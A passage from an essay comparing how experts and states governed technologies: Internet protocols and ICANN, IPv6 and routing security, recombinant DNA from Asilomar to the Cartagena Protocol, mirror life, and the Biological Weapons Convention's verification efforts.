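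The US government supported both sides. Its official policy favoured OSI from the mid-1980s, when the Defense Department accepted advice to move away from TCP/IP. A purchasing rule from NIST, the US standards institute, required federal agencies to use selected OSI protocols when they bought comparable network products. According to Internet Hall of Fame's *Untold Internet* (2015), almost all other governments opposed the Internet's adoption and saw it as a non-standard American technology.

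Even the Internet's own leaders promised to accommodate OSI. In *Explaining the Role of GOSIP*, Cerf and Mills (1990) wrote on behalf of the board that supervised the IETF, saying the board was fully committed to integrating OSI. One of the IETF's eight areas of work dealt only with OSI integration.

American research agencies funded TCP/IP. ARPA paid programmers to build it into popular operating systems, including the University of California's version of Unix. The National Science Foundation funded two networks that used it. Most importantly, on 1 January 1983 ARPA stopped supporting the older protocol on its own network, the ARPANET, so its contractors had to switch or lose their connection.

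The American mandates of 1983 and 1990 had very different results. In 1983 the software worked, and ARPA owned the network and cut off anyone who refused to comply. The 1990 purchasing rule required agencies to buy OSI products when, as Cerf and Mills acknowledged, commercial products were scarce and the standards for routing, directories and network management were unfinished. Agencies could keep their existing networks, buy other protocols as well, and grant themselves waivers, and NIST was not responsible for enforcing the rule. In 1995 NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publications (FIPS) 146-2* announced the end of the requirement and allowed agencies to buy products based on IETF standards.

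By then TCP/IP had a large lead in users. In *OSI*, a message to a mailing list on Internet history, Chiappa (2013) thinks Russell gives too little weight to this head start. A network of *n* computers has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so one with 1,000 computers allows 499,500 connections, while one with 100 allows 4,950. A newcomer gains more by joining the larger network, so the gap grows. *The Business of Internetworking* (2022) adds that start-ups such as 3Com and Cisco made products to meet the demand and taught customers why they might want them.

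The IETF's procedures probably explain less of the victory than its motto suggests. It first met three years after the ARPANET switch, when the core protocols already existed. Its engineers could also agree more easily than ISO's delegates because they were more alike. In *OSI*, from the same online discussion, Day (2013) argues that every consensus process gets messier as participation widens, and that the IETF was quick only while it was homogeneous. Dave Crocker, another veteran, disputed this and blamed OSI's process.

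Some of OSI's technical work is still in use. Large network operators use IS-IS, a routing protocol from the OSI effort, and the certificates that secure web connections follow X.509, a format that the CCITT published in 1988.

### Who controls names and numbers

Protocols can spread without a central office, but addresses and domain names need one. Somebody has to make sure that no two networks use the same addresses, which would send data to the wrong place, and to decide who runs domains such as .com. Jon Postel, a researcher at the University of Southern California, kept the records of both for many years under US government contracts. In January 1998 he asked eight of the twelve organisations that ran the root servers, which hold the master list of top-level domains, to copy the list from his computer instead of the official one. They did so, but US officials then told him to reverse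 the change, and he complied.

Later that year the US Department of Commerce arranged for a new Californian non-profit corporation, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), to take over the work. Companies, engineers and user groups helped run it, while other governments could only advise it through a committee. The Commerce Department kept final authority over changes to the master list.

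Many governments objected to this arrangement at the World Summit on the Information Society, which the UN held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. In Geneva they could not agree on what "Internet governance" meant, so they asked the UN Secretary-General to appoint a working group. Its 40 members, from governments, business and civil society, produced a definition, a proposal for a discussion forum, and four models of oversight. One model would have given the American role to a UN council, while another left existing arrangements largely unchanged. About two weeks before the report appeared, the United States announced that it would keep its role. In Tunis, governments used the experts' work on questions where no powerful state had already taken a position. They adopted the definition and created the Internet Governance Forum, which cannot make binding decisions, but they adopted none of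 the four models of oversight.

In December 2012 governments met in Dubai to revise the ITU's 1988 telecommunications treaty. ITU conferences normally work by consensus, but Iran called a vote on a clause about states' access to telecommunications services. The clause passed by 77 votes to 33, with 8 abstentions. The United States and many of its allies refused to sign the revised treaty. In total, 89 states signed and 55 did not. The treaty's articles on spam and network security were short, but opponents feared they would give governments a pretext to control content. Opponents also objected to an attached resolution on the ITU's role in Internet matters.

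Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about American surveillance made US oversight of ICANN harder to defend. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the growing importance of security also revived claims of national sovereignty, and China, Iran and Russia pushed back against the existing arrangements. In 2014 the Commerce Department offered to give up its role, provided no government or intergovernmental body replaced it. ICANN's participants spent two years writing new accountability rules, and the US contract expired on 1 October 2016.

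The UN's 20-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) ended in December 2025. Afnic, the registry for France's .fr domain, reports that objections to a late draft covered several dozen paragraphs and that a compromise also drew objections days before the deadline. The president of the General Assembly intervened, and the Assembly adopted the outcome by consensus on 17 December, according to ITU's *WSIS+20 Review*. Internet Society's *WSIS+20 Reaffirms Multistakeholder Governance and a Lasting IGF* reports that the text makes the Internet Governance Forum permanent. Governments probably accepted this more readily because the forum has no power over them. A coalition of technical organisations welcomed the result, according to CADE's *Technical Community Coalition for Multistakeholderism welcomes WSIS+20 outcome on internet governance*. But Digital Watch's *Afternoon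 session* describes continuing tension between supporters of shared governance and supporters of state sovereignty. The next review will be in 2035.

### Did states decide everything?

In *The Global Governance of the Internet: Bringing the State Back In* (2004), the political scientist Daniel Drezner argues that powerful states, rather than self-governing engineers, were in charge of the Internet. Cato Unbound's *How Global Should Government Be* summarises his wider argument that the rest of the world may follow when the great powers coordinate their standards, but that global coordination usually fails when adjustment would cost those powers too much. On this view, private bodies such as ICANN operate because powerful states find them convenient.

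The history of ICANN is good evidence for the state-first view. In 1997 Internet engineers and the ITU backed a plan to manage new domains through a body in Geneva. The US government opposed the plan and arranged for ICANN instead. It then kept its oversight of ICANN for 18 years, despite objections from much of the world, and set the conditions for giving it up.

In his reply *Drezner muffs Internet governance* (Internet Governance Project, 2007), the scholar Milton Mueller concedes that governments still had the most influence, but calls this historically contingent and already changing. He argues that ICANN is a deliberate departure from government by national states, because people and firms can take part in its decisions without going through their governments.

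Events since 2007 support part of each argument. The United States gave up its contract with ICANN, and ICANN continued without it. But governments set limits on the transfer, and they can still regulate the companies and cables inside their borders.

The OSI contest is harder for Drezner to explain. By the late 1980s the United States and the main European governments had coordinated on OSI as the standard, but it lost to TCP/IP. The American government was itself divided, with the Commerce Department supporting OSI and the research agencies supporting TCP/IP, so the American state won only in the sense that some of its agencies had paid for the winning technology. State money mattered a great deal, but the preferences that governments formally expressed did not predict the outcome.

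Companies also had more influence than either the state's or the engineers' account suggests. They employed many of the people who wrote the standards. *The Business of Internetworking* notes that insiders consistently worry about firms capturing standards bodies. The same concern applies to AI standards written by companies and experts.

### The slow move to IPv6

TCP/IP has been extremely durable, but engineers have had mixed success in correcting its faults. IPv4, the version of the Internet Protocol that the ARPANET adopted in 1983, has 2³² addresses (about 4.3 billion), which is fewer than one per person today. Engineers saw the shortage coming by the early 1990s and by the middle of the decade had a replacement, IPv6, with 2¹²⁸ addresses (about 3.4 × 10³⁸).

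Choosing the replacement caused the IETF's worst quarrel. In 1992 its supervisory board recommended a protocol based on CLNP, OSI's datagram standard. Russell says that hundreds of engineers protested and removed their leaders because of a prejudice against OSI, which deprived them of useful technical ideas. Crocker (2013, in *OSI*), who was on the steering group at the time, calls this a gross mischaracterisation. He thinks CLNP had a reasonable chance until the board chose it before the community had finished comparing the candidates. Day replies that the rules of the later contest were meant to exclude CLNP. Whichever account is right, rough consensus did not keep politics out of this technical choice.

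A serious practical drawback of the design is that a computer using only IPv6 cannot communicate directly with one using only IPv4. A network that adopts IPv6 must therefore keep IPv4 running, or pay for translation, until nearly everyone else has moved, so early adopters bear these costs while receiving little of the benefit.

*Towards a Non-Binary View of IPv6 Adoption* (2025) cites Google's measurements, in which the share of users able to use IPv6 rose from under 1% in 2012 to nearly 50% by 2025, about thirty years after the first specification. This share overstates actual use, because these users fall back on IPv4 whenever a site or application does not support IPv6.

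IPv6 adoption differs widely between countries. *WikIPedia* (2025) cites RIPE, which coordinates Internet addresses in Europe and nearby regions, for rates of 77% in India and 7% in Serbia. India's lead owes much to the mobile company Jio, which opened its network in 2016 and offered IPv6 from the start. A new operator has no old equipment to replace and may not be able to get enough IPv4 addresses.

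Many older networks let thousands of customers share one IPv4 address instead. *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses* (2026) finds that about half the traffic from heavily shared addresses comes from customers who also have IPv6. For them, sharing may be a temporary step in the move to IPv6. The rest comes from customers without IPv6, and sharing may prolong their dependence on IPv4, especially in Africa, where IPv6 deployment is exceptionally low.

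The IETF corrected the specification reasonably fast, but it could not make anyone use it. ARPA could force a change in 1983 because it controlled the network. Nobody controls today's Internet that way, and the IETF has nothing like the Montreal Protocol's adjustments, which bind every party after a vote.

### Routing security

Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol, which dates from 1989, to decide where to send traffic. Each network announces which addresses it can reach, its neighbours pass the information on, and in the original design every network accepts it without checking. In February 2008 Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube inside Pakistan by announcing a false route to 256 of YouTube's addresses. Its foreign provider passed the announcement on to the rest of the world. YouTube was announcing a block of 1,024 addresses that included those 256, but routers choose the route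 to the smaller, more specific block. Much of YouTube's traffic therefore went to Pakistan, and the site was unreachable for many users for about two hours.

In 2012 the IETF published the framework for a partial remedy, in which the holder of a block of addresses signs a record naming the network that may announce it. Other networks can then reject announcements that conflict with the record. In May 2024 the share of IPv4 routes covered by such records passed 50%. A record has no effect unless other networks check it, and many still do not.

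The check also covers only the last network on a route. An attacker can pass it by claiming to be a neighbour of the rightful network and putting that network's number at the end of the false route. In 2017 the IETF published a stronger protocol, BGPsec, which requires each network along the route to sign the announcement. An operator therefore gains little from BGPsec until the neighbouring networks have it too, and hardly any operators use it.

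Securing internet routes is technically difficult, but incentives matter at least as much. An operator pays to filter false routes, while much of the benefit goes to other networks' customers. Governments can change these incentives, at least for companies in their own territory. In June 2024 the US Federal Communications Commission proposed that the country's nine largest broadband providers file confidential plans for securing their routes.

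## Genetic engineering and the Cartagena Protocol

Biologists wrote safety rules for genetic engineering in the 1970s, and most American laboratories had to follow them because government agencies paid for most of the research and attached the rules to their grants. The engineers who designed BGPsec had no comparable way to make network operators install it. Grant conditions were little use in the 1990s, when companies began shipping modified crops across borders, so governments negotiated the Cartagena Protocol. Genetic engineering has therefore had an expert-first regime and a mostly state-first one, although the two dealt with rather different problems.

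### The pause of 1974

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from the monkey virus SV40 into the bacterium *E. coli*. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters, and *E. coli* lives in the human gut. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, adds that SV40 had already contaminated some batches of polio vaccine. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned Berg to object, and Berg dropped the experiment.

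By 1973 biologists had much easier ways of making recombinant DNA, which joins pieces of DNA from different sources. Scientists at a conference that summer asked the US National Academy of Sciences to consider the risks, and the Academy formed a committee under Berg. In July 1974 its members published a letter in *Science*. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to postpone two types of experiment:

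- giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance;
- linking DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria or other cells.

They admitted that they were judging potential risks with little data. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee and write guidelines, and called for an international meeting. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the pause.

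### Asilomar

The meeting took place at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, records 155 participants, of whom 83 came from American institutions, 51 from institutions abroad and 21 from the press. The organisers invited people who were doing or planning recombinant DNA research and specialists who could help assess its hazards. They did not seek official government representatives.

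According to Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, Berg seems to have largely chosen the guests himself. Nobody came from Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists that included opponents of genetic engineering. One of its members thought a single left-winger among 150 people would have been walking into "a set-up."

The organisers also kept the agenda narrow. David Baltimore, one of the five, ruled out biological weapons in the opening remarks, and the programme left out the genetic modification of human beings. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by the campaign site GMWatch, describes the focus as "on the means, not the ends." Many of the leading participants met again 25 years later. According to the reunion's organiser in Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing*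 (2015), they agreed that the conference had succeeded only because the organisers had limited it to safety. This is plausible, because biologists could agree on what kind of laboratory an experiment needed without agreeing on whether anyone should genetically modify people.

Many of the scientists were also impatient to get back to work. Alexander Capron, a law professor who attended, told Michigan Public (2025) that worries about danger had prompted the meeting, but that most of the scientists were more excited about the research ahead. Lawyers at the meeting warned them that if they did not regulate the research, somebody else would. The organisers drafted a provisional statement at the end of the third day, and on the last day participants argued over each section and voted by show of hands.

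The central idea was to match the strength of containment to the estimated risk of each experiment. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out four levels:

| Level | Main precautions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature |
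| Low | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols | Putting DNA from cold-blooded animals into bacteria |
| Moderate | Gloves, air pressure below that outside, bacteria that grow poorly outside a laboratory | Putting unsorted DNA fragments from mammals or birds into bacteria |
| High | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treatment of air and waste, rigorously tested weakened bacteria | Making a virulent human pathogen resistant to more drugs |

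They advised against some experiments for the time being at any containment level, including work with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, with toxin genes, and with more than ten litres of bacteria that could make harmful products.

Weakened bacteria were the most original part of the scheme. Suppose a bacterium has a one in 1,000 chance of escaping the laboratory, and a weakened strain that escapes has a one in a million chance of surviving outside. If these chances are independent, the combined risk is one in a billion. The calculation fails if one mistake defeats both barriers, such as using an ordinary strain in a room that is safe only for the weakened one. The statement therefore required researchers to test the weakened strains before relying on them. Nobody yet knew how well laboratory bacteria survived in the wild, so the organisers called the classification provisional and expected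 to tighten or relax it.

### The NIH guidelines

The NIH turned the Asilomar recommendations into guidelines in June 1976. At first the guidelines bound only NIH-funded researchers, as Johnson (1982) explains in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*. Other federal agencies then imposed them on the work they funded, and most companies followed them voluntarily.

The public had not been at Asilomar, and many people did not accept that scientists had settled the matter. Several states and cities passed their own rules. Congress considered bills that ranged from halting the research completely to licensing laboratories. Two of them got through full committee, but neither chamber voted on any of the bills in 1977 or 1978.

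Meanwhile, experience suggested that the guidelines were too strict, and the NIH relaxed them in stages:

1. **December 1978.** A new version introduced a procedure for revision. The NIH had to publish proposed changes at least 30 days before its advisory committee discussed them in public, and its director then decided. The committee also gained 14 members, six of whom were not biologists.
2. **January 1980.** The NIH lowered the precautions for many experiments with K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli* that about 80% of studies used.
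3. **July 1981.** It exempted research with K-12 from the guidelines.
4. **April 1982.** It loosened the rest but kept them mandatory for institutions with NIH money. Baltimore and the biologist Allan Campbell had proposed a purely voluntary code. The advisory committee instead voted 17 to 3 for the mandatory version.

The experts who had made the rules too strict corrected them within about six years. Many of them did the research themselves, so they also had an interest in loosening the rules. LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served on the committee, wrote the foreword to the memoir of Fredrickson, the NIH director at the time. In it, he writes that the worst fault of the 1976 rules was that they lacked a clear procedure for revision. He thinks the episode delayed research by two or three years at most. Fredrickson also thought that restricting the experiments made it harder to find out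 how dangerous they were.

### From laboratories to fields

Containment is of little use for crops, because farmers plant them outdoors. The 1976 guidelines had told researchers not to release modified organisms. By the early 1980s companies wanted field trials, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members were mostly rich countries, asked a group of experts for safety principles.

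The group spent three years on its report, and in July 1986 member governments endorsed its approach in the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council concerning Safety Considerations for Applications of Recombinant DNA*. For factories, they recommended organisms of inherently low risk and good industrial practice. For farming, they recommended an independent review of each case and a gradual move from the laboratory to the greenhouse, then to small and finally large field trials. They thought it too early for general international guidelines on agricultural releases, and declared that there was "no scientific basis for specific legislation" on recombinant DNA organisms.

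European governments soon legislated anyway, and the European Community adopted two directives on genetically modified organisms in 1990. According to the Belgian Biosafety Server's *Biosafety worldwide*, this legislation went against industrial countries' general preference for letting developers assess their own products.

American regulators reasoned that a weedkiller-resistant plant poses the same hazards whether a breeder made it by crossing plants or by inserting a gene, so they should judge the finished product. Europeans objected that the technique could combine genes from almost any species, and that nobody had much experience with the results. Biology helps with the first objection, but the second is partly a dispute about who must prove what before a crop goes on sale, which the OECD's experts could not settle for governments.

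The disagreement became a trade dispute when companies began selling modified crops in the mid-1990s. By 1998, three-quarters of the world's land planted with these crops was in the United States, according to *U.S. Derails Biosafety Protocol*. American soybeans and maize were shipped in bulk to countries that had not approved them, some of which had no approval system.

### Article 19(3) and an unused expert report

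Malaysia proposed international safety measures in November 1991, during talks on what became the Convention on Biological Diversity. Its main demand was that nobody should send a modified organism to a country without that country's prior consent. Veit Koester, a Danish official who later chaired the Protocol talks, traces the Protocol to this proposal in the Convention Secretariat's *From Negotiation to Implementation* (2003).

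In May 1992 Malaysia accepted a weaker text in return for American agreement on wording about the convention's funding. Article 19(3) required the parties only to "consider the need for and modalities of a protocol", including a procedure for advance informed agreement. Governments had written the future treaty's main mechanism into the convention before any expert body had advised them on it.

The UN Environment Programme then appointed an expert panel, which recommended a protocol and suggested its contents. Only two of the experts disagreed. The panel published its report in April 1993, but the report never became an official document at the governments' meetings. Koester nevertheless thinks most of its recommendations ended up in the Protocol in some form. Governments still spent years arguing over the Protocol.

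Governments started again in 1995 with a panel of 15 experts they had nominated. It met in Cairo and gave no clear recommendation. In July a larger group of government experts met in Madrid, where most delegations favoured a protocol. In November the parties to the convention created a working group to negotiate one focused on movement across borders.

### Cartagena and Montreal

The working group met six times between July 1996 and February 1999. It built its draft from texts that governments submitted, whereas the convention's negotiators had worked from a secretariat draft. Koester observes that each delegation felt it owned its wording and was reluctant to give it up. The draft that reached the last session, in Cartagena, Colombia, had about 500 passages in square brackets, which mark disagreement. The comparable draft of the convention had about 250.

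By then governments had formed five blocs. The Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity's *The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety* lists their members:

| Bloc | Members | What it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Miami Group | Argentina, Australia, Canada, Chile, Uruguay, United States | No advance consent for bulk crops; no weakening of trade rules |
| Like-Minded Group | Most developing countries, including China | Wide coverage, including products made from modified organisms; liability for damage |
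| European Union | EU members | A right to act on precaution; equal standing with trade agreements |
| Compromise Group | Japan, Mexico, Norway, South Korea, Switzerland; later New Zealand and Singapore | A middle course that exporters and importers could both accept |
| Central and Eastern Europe | Countries of the region outside the EU | Usually something close to the EU position |

Gebre Egziabher, who negotiated for Ethiopia on the opposing side, asserts in *Outstanding Issues of the Biosafety Negotiations* that the Miami Group wanted no regulation at all. The group's stated objection was narrower. Farmers Weekly's *Global GMO talks fail* (1999) reports that it rejected a last-minute EU proposal as harmful to free trade.

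Koester offered a text without brackets, but it satisfied too few delegations, and the parties suspended the meeting. Colombia's environment minister, Juan Mayr, took over the talks. Mayr recalls that every bloc except the Miami Group had made concessions. He later thought the group's refusal had been "a blessing in disguise" because it drew public attention to modified food and put pressure on the exporters.

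Mayr also changed the seating for the Vienna talks in September 1999. One small team from each bloc sat with the chair at a hexagonal table, while other delegations sat behind their own spokespeople. The talks still focused on trade law. According to IATP, an American policy institute, the Compromise Group pointed out that the World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety and plant and animal health already allowed for precaution, and the Miami Group replied that the agreement was not an environmental one.

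The final session opened in Montreal in January 2000, and more than thirty ministers took part. SUNS (2000) reports that on the last evening, precaution and the protocol's relationship with other agreements were still the hardest points. Governments adopted the Cartagena Protocol at 4:50 a.m. on 29 January. It took effect in September 2003.

### How the Protocol works

Advance informed agreement applies before the first shipment of a living modified organism that the importer will release into the environment, such as seed for planting:

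1. The exporter notifies the importing government in writing and describes the organism, its intended use and any existing risk assessment.
2. The importing government acknowledges the notice within 90 days.
3. It makes sure that someone carries out a risk assessment. It can require the exporter to do this and to pay for it.
4. Within 270 days of the notice, it approves the import, refuses it, asks for more information or extends the deadline. Silence does not count as consent.
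5. It can change its decision when new evidence appears, and the exporter can ask it to reconsider.

The protocol's advance informed agreement procedure does not cover modified grain intended for food, feed or processing, which makes up most of the trade. A government that approves such a crop for domestic use must inform the others through an online clearing-house within 15 days, and importing countries then decide under their own laws. Bulk shipments need only carry a statement that they "may contain" modified organisms. Exporting countries therefore got most of what they wanted on commodities.

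Under Annex III, risk assessors identify new traits that might cause harm, estimate how likely and how serious the harm would be, combine the two into an overall risk, and recommend whether it is acceptable or manageable. They compare the organism with its unmodified parent in the environment that will receive it. For example, a gene that could spread from maize to its wild relatives matters in Mexico, where those relatives grow, but not in Norway. These steps resemble the OECD's 1986 case-by-case approach, so experts influenced the method even though governments controlled the treaty.

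The *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety*, a supplementary agreement to the Convention on Biological Diversity, reaffirms the precautionary approach in its preamble and gives it some force in its operative text. Article 10 allows, but does not require, a country to refuse an import or attach conditions when there is scientific uncertainty about possible harm. Annex III adds that missing knowledge does not by itself show that a risk is high, low or acceptable.

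The negotiators reached no real agreement on trade law. One paragraph of the preamble states that the Protocol does not change any party's rights under existing agreements, and the next states that this does not make the Protocol subordinate to them. Each side could therefore cite a paragraph that supported its position.

### Members, exporters and the WTO

The Protocol has more than 170 parties, but Uruguay is the only member of the Miami Group to have joined. The United States cannot join unless it first ratifies the biodiversity convention. Argentina, Canada and Chile signed the Protocol without ratifying it, and Australia did neither. Brazil and Paraguay, which also export large amounts of modified soybeans, are parties, so not all large exporters have stayed out. Companies in countries outside the Protocol must still obey the laws of the countries they sell to.

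In May 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) about how the EU handled approvals of genetically modified products. A WTO panel ruled in September 2006 that the EU had in practice stopped approving these products between June 1999 and August 2003, causing "undue delay". It also ruled against bans that six EU countries had imposed on products that the EU had already approved and its scientific committees had assessed favourably. The panel considered the evidence sufficient for a proper risk assessment, so the six countries could not rely on the WTO rule that permits provisional measures when evidence is insufficient.

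The EU had cited the Protocol in its defence, but the panel declined to take it into account because not every WTO member had joined, and none of the three complainants had. This seriously limited a treaty about trade, since the largest exporters could avoid its effect in WTO disputes by staying out. The panel did not decide whether modified crops were safe or whether the EU could require approval before sale. It also did not have to decide what happens when both sides in a trade dispute belong to the Protocol.

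The parties have also struggled to agree on how to apply Annex III. An expert group spent years on detailed guidance, but in 2016 the parties merely took note of it as a voluntary tool. In 2024 they welcomed voluntary guidance on gene drives, which are genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population faster than ordinary inheritance allows. At a scientific advisory meeting in October 2025, a few parties, led by Panama, blocked further guidance and a new expert group, according to *Discussions on risk assessment of living modified organisms stuck in a loop* (Lim, 2025), a report for the Third World Network, which campaigns for strict rules. Opponents of more guidance generally argue that Annex III is sufficient and that regulators already have experience with it. This argument is fairly convincing for familiar crops but much less so for organisms that nobody has released before.

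The Protocol's advisers have much less freedom to revise technical advice than the NIH committee had. The NIH could relax its rules after a committee vote and a decision by one director. The Protocol's parties work by consensus, and even voluntary guidance can affect which products a country admits. Laboratory research was also easier to regulate because most of the people who had to follow the rules wanted the research to continue safely, whereas grain exporters and cautious importers had no comparable common interest.

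### Synthetic biology and mirror life

Synthetic biology, the design and construction of new biological parts and organisms, has reopened the question of the Protocol's scope. Many of its products count as living modified organisms under the Protocol, but governments have handled the wider subject mainly under the parent convention. In 2018 they called for caution and case-by-case risk assessment before any release of gene drives. In 2022 they set up regular scanning for new developments. In 2024, at Cali, Colombia, they agreed to work towards a plan to build developing countries' capacity and to have an expert group examine benefits and possible harms, but, as in 2018 and 2022, they did not ban any technique.

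Scientists moved first on mirror life. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, called left-handed and right-handed. Living things build their proteins from only left-handed amino acids and their DNA with only right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Chemists have already made mirror proteins, some of which could be useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but nobody has made a mirror cell.

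In December 2024 Kate Adamala and 37 colleagues warned in *Science* that nobody should make a mirror bacterium, one built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary bacteria, without strong evidence that it would be safe. Immune systems recognise many bacteria by the shape of their molecules, so people, animals and plants might have weak defences against a mirror bacterium. The viruses and many of the predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack it either. It might be able to feed on simple nutrients that have no handedness. The scientists published a technical report of about 300 pages with the warning and estimated that a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away. Adamala had worked towards making a mirror cell but stopped.

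Like Berg's group in 1974, these scientists proposed limits on work that some of them had wanted to do, but they did so much earlier in the technology's development. Berg's colleagues already had the techniques they were asking others not to use, whereas a mirror cell still needs many separate advances. The 2024 group also included specialists in immunology, ecology and security from the beginning.

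Scientists discussed mirror life at a February 2025 meeting for Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary and held further conferences in Paris and Manchester that year. A UNESCO bioethics committee has recommended a precautionary global moratorium on mirror cells. Deciding where research should stop is difficult because a mirror ribosome, which would assemble mirror proteins, could make drug production much cheaper but would also be one of the hardest parts of a mirror cell to build. Researchers would give up almost nothing today under a rule against finished mirror cells, but they would give up more under a rule against the ribosome. Funders could not enforce either rule on a laboratory with its own money.

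## The biological and chemical weapons conventions

In the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, governments promised not to turn diseases into weapons. The convention provides no inspectors to check that promise, while the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 provides some of the most intrusive inspections in any treaty. Governments negotiated both at the disarmament conference in Geneva. Chemists, inspectors and companies had spent more than a decade working out how to check a chemical weapons ban before governments finished the text, but hardly anyone had done such work for the biological ban.

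### A ban without inspectors

Until the late 1960s diplomats treated chemical and biological weapons as one subject. In 1968 Britain proposed to separate them and deal with biological weapons first, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. It submitted a draft treaty in July 1969. The Soviet Union insisted on a joint ban until March 1971, when it offered its own draft on biological weapons. On 5 August the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical texts, and negotiators finished the convention's text on 28 September. The General Assembly approved the convention that December by 110 votes to none.

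Governments moved quickly to ban biological weapons because they thought they were giving up very little. Such weapons work slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the attacker's own troops. Britain had abandoned its offensive programme in the 1950s, and President Nixon renounced American biological weapons in November 1969. Each superpower still held tens of thousands of tonnes of chemical weapons, so governments started with biological weapons, where they could most easily accept a ban without proof of compliance. British officials also doubted that inspections could work, and the Soviet government did not want foreign inspectors.

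Fourteen experts reported to the UN Secretary-General in 1969 on the dangers of chemical and biological weapons, and a World Health Organization group followed with its own report in 1970. Tuzmukhamedov, in *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*, presumes that negotiators took the second report into account. Both reports described the weapons' effects on people but did not explain how to verify a ban. SIPRI's *The Prevention of CBW* notes that the Swedish peace research institute ran two experimental verification projects, but these took place outside the talks.

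The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological agents in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. This wording has lasted well because it does not depend on a list that new discoveries could make obsolete. But it leaves inspectors little to measure, because the same flask of anthrax bacteria may be legal in a vaccine laboratory and illegal in a weapons plant.

Britain's 1969 draft provided for an automatic investigation by the UN Secretary-General whenever a state complained of a biological attack. The convention's final text left this out, and Hansard (1971), the British parliamentary record, shows a member asking whether the government would try to restore it. Member states that suspect a violation can consult one another or complain to the Security Council, where the permanent members, including the United States and the Soviet Union, could veto an investigation of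 themselves.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union was one of the Biological Weapons Convention's three depositaries, the governments that keep its official copies. Within about two years of signing, it began building Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that developed biological weapons on a larger scale than any country had before. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected the truth, but the convention gave it no way to send inspectors.

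Defectors exposed the programme from 1989 onwards. The convention's own procedures had failed to detect it, as Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) point out in *Governing dual-use technologies*. President Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992. That September, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's biological sites, but the visits stopped within a few years. NTI, an American security organisation, says the programme "supposedly" closed in 1992, and the US government still accuses Russia of having a biological weapons programme.

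### VEREX and its 21 measures

In September 1991, after the Gulf War had drawn attention to Iraq's biological weapons, the convention's members appointed a group of government experts to examine possible verification measures "from a scientific and technical standpoint." The group, known as VEREX, was open to every member state. It held four two-week sessions in 1992 and 1993 under a Hungarian diplomat, Tibor Tóth. As VEREX's *Report* (1993) sets out, delegations suggested 21 measures, which the chairman sorted into seven categories:

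| Where | Category | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Off-site | Information monitoring | Publications; legislation; data on transfers and production; information-sharing between countries |
| Off-site | Data exchange | Declarations; notifications |
| Off-site | Remote sensing | Satellites; aircraft; ground-based surveillance |
| Off-site | Inspections | Sampling; observation; auditing |
| On-site | Exchange visits | International arrangements |
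| On-site | Inspections | Interviews; visual inspection; identifying key equipment; auditing; sampling; medical examination |
| On-site | Continuous monitoring | Instruments; resident staff |

The experts assessed what information each measure would provide, whether it could distinguish permitted from forbidden work, what it would cost, and how it might affect research and trade secrets. No measure was sufficient alone, and some could not distinguish a vaccine plant from a weapons plant.

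Combinations of verification measures looked better than single measures. For instance, a government might declare a vaccine plant, satellite images might show a second building that the declaration left out, and inspectors could then ask to see inside. VEREX examined five such combinations as examples, but its mandate did not allow it to recommend one as a verification system. VEREX also left open which agents, and in what quantities, should count as suspicious.

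The Netherlands and Canada ran a trial inspection at a large vaccine plant, and Britain ran another at a pharmaceutical pilot plant. All three governments reported that the inspectors' access had not compromised commercial secrets. These results were encouraging, but they came from only two plants, and the hosts had volunteered.

VEREX concluded unanimously that some of the measures would strengthen the convention. Its members could agree partly because the conclusion did not commit any government to admitting inspectors.

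### The protocol talks, 1995 to 2001

A special conference in September 1994 set up a second group to negotiate a binding agreement. The mandate, which Dando and Whitby (2025) reprint, said the measures should cover all relevant facilities, be reliable and cost-effective, and intrude as little as possible. These aims are in tension. Governments also added confidence-building measures, definitions, and cooperation in peaceful biology, which developing countries especially wanted.

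Robert Mathews, a scientific adviser to the Australian delegation in both the chemical and biological weapons talks, recalls in The Trench's *Reflections of a negotiator on the BTWC Ad Hoc Group* that many negotiators regarded the new chemical convention's verification rules as a "blueprint" and that some expected to finish by late 1996. But the group met for 24 sessions over more than six years. Revill, Borrie and Lennane (2022) report in *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime* that the last version of its working draft had over 1,000 passages in square brackets.

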